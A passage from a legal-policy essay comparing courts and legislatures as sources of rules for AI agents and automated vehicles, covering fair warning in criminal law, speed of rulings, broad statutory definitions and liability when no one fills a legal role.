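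The strongest reason to leave gaps in criminal law to legislatures is that people should have fair warning of what is punishable. When a court stretches a word in a criminal statute, it applies the new reading to conduct that has already happened, as the Hoge Raad did with the dentist who stopped his electricity meter. A new offence created by a legislature normally applies only to later conduct. Lack of warning is a weaker objection in civil cases, because somebody has to bear the loss and the victim had no warning either. A deployer that profits from an AI agent can also insure against an uncertain rule more easily than a stranger can insure against harm from the agent.

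Courts usually act faster than legislatures, but their rulings resolve fewer questions. NHTSA, interpreting its own regulations much as a court would, answered Google within three months. The Ninth Circuit ruled on Perplexity's browser nine months after Amazon sued, but its ruling may not apply to a browser that runs on the provider's computers. Legislatures vary widely in speed. Germany needed about a year to make taking electricity an offence, while the British government expected the Automated Vehicles Act to be fully in force only in the second half of 2027, three years after Parliament passed it.

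A broad definition matters most when the consequences are severe. AB 316 covers everything from spam filters to AI agents, but this does little harm to careful defendants because the law only removes a bad excuse. A criminal offence with the same scope could deter useful research. Legislatures can safely use broad definitions in laws about compensation, but should define offences that carry prison sentences more narrowly.

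Rules made by courts or legislatures can go out of date, as California's list of telephones did. The Automated Vehicles Act names roles instead of devices, so a company can fill the same role even if its software changes. That approach works as long as somebody fills the role. For an AI agent that has no owner and has never asked for permission, the statute would have to specify who pays when nobody fills the role, as the rules on untraced drivers already do.
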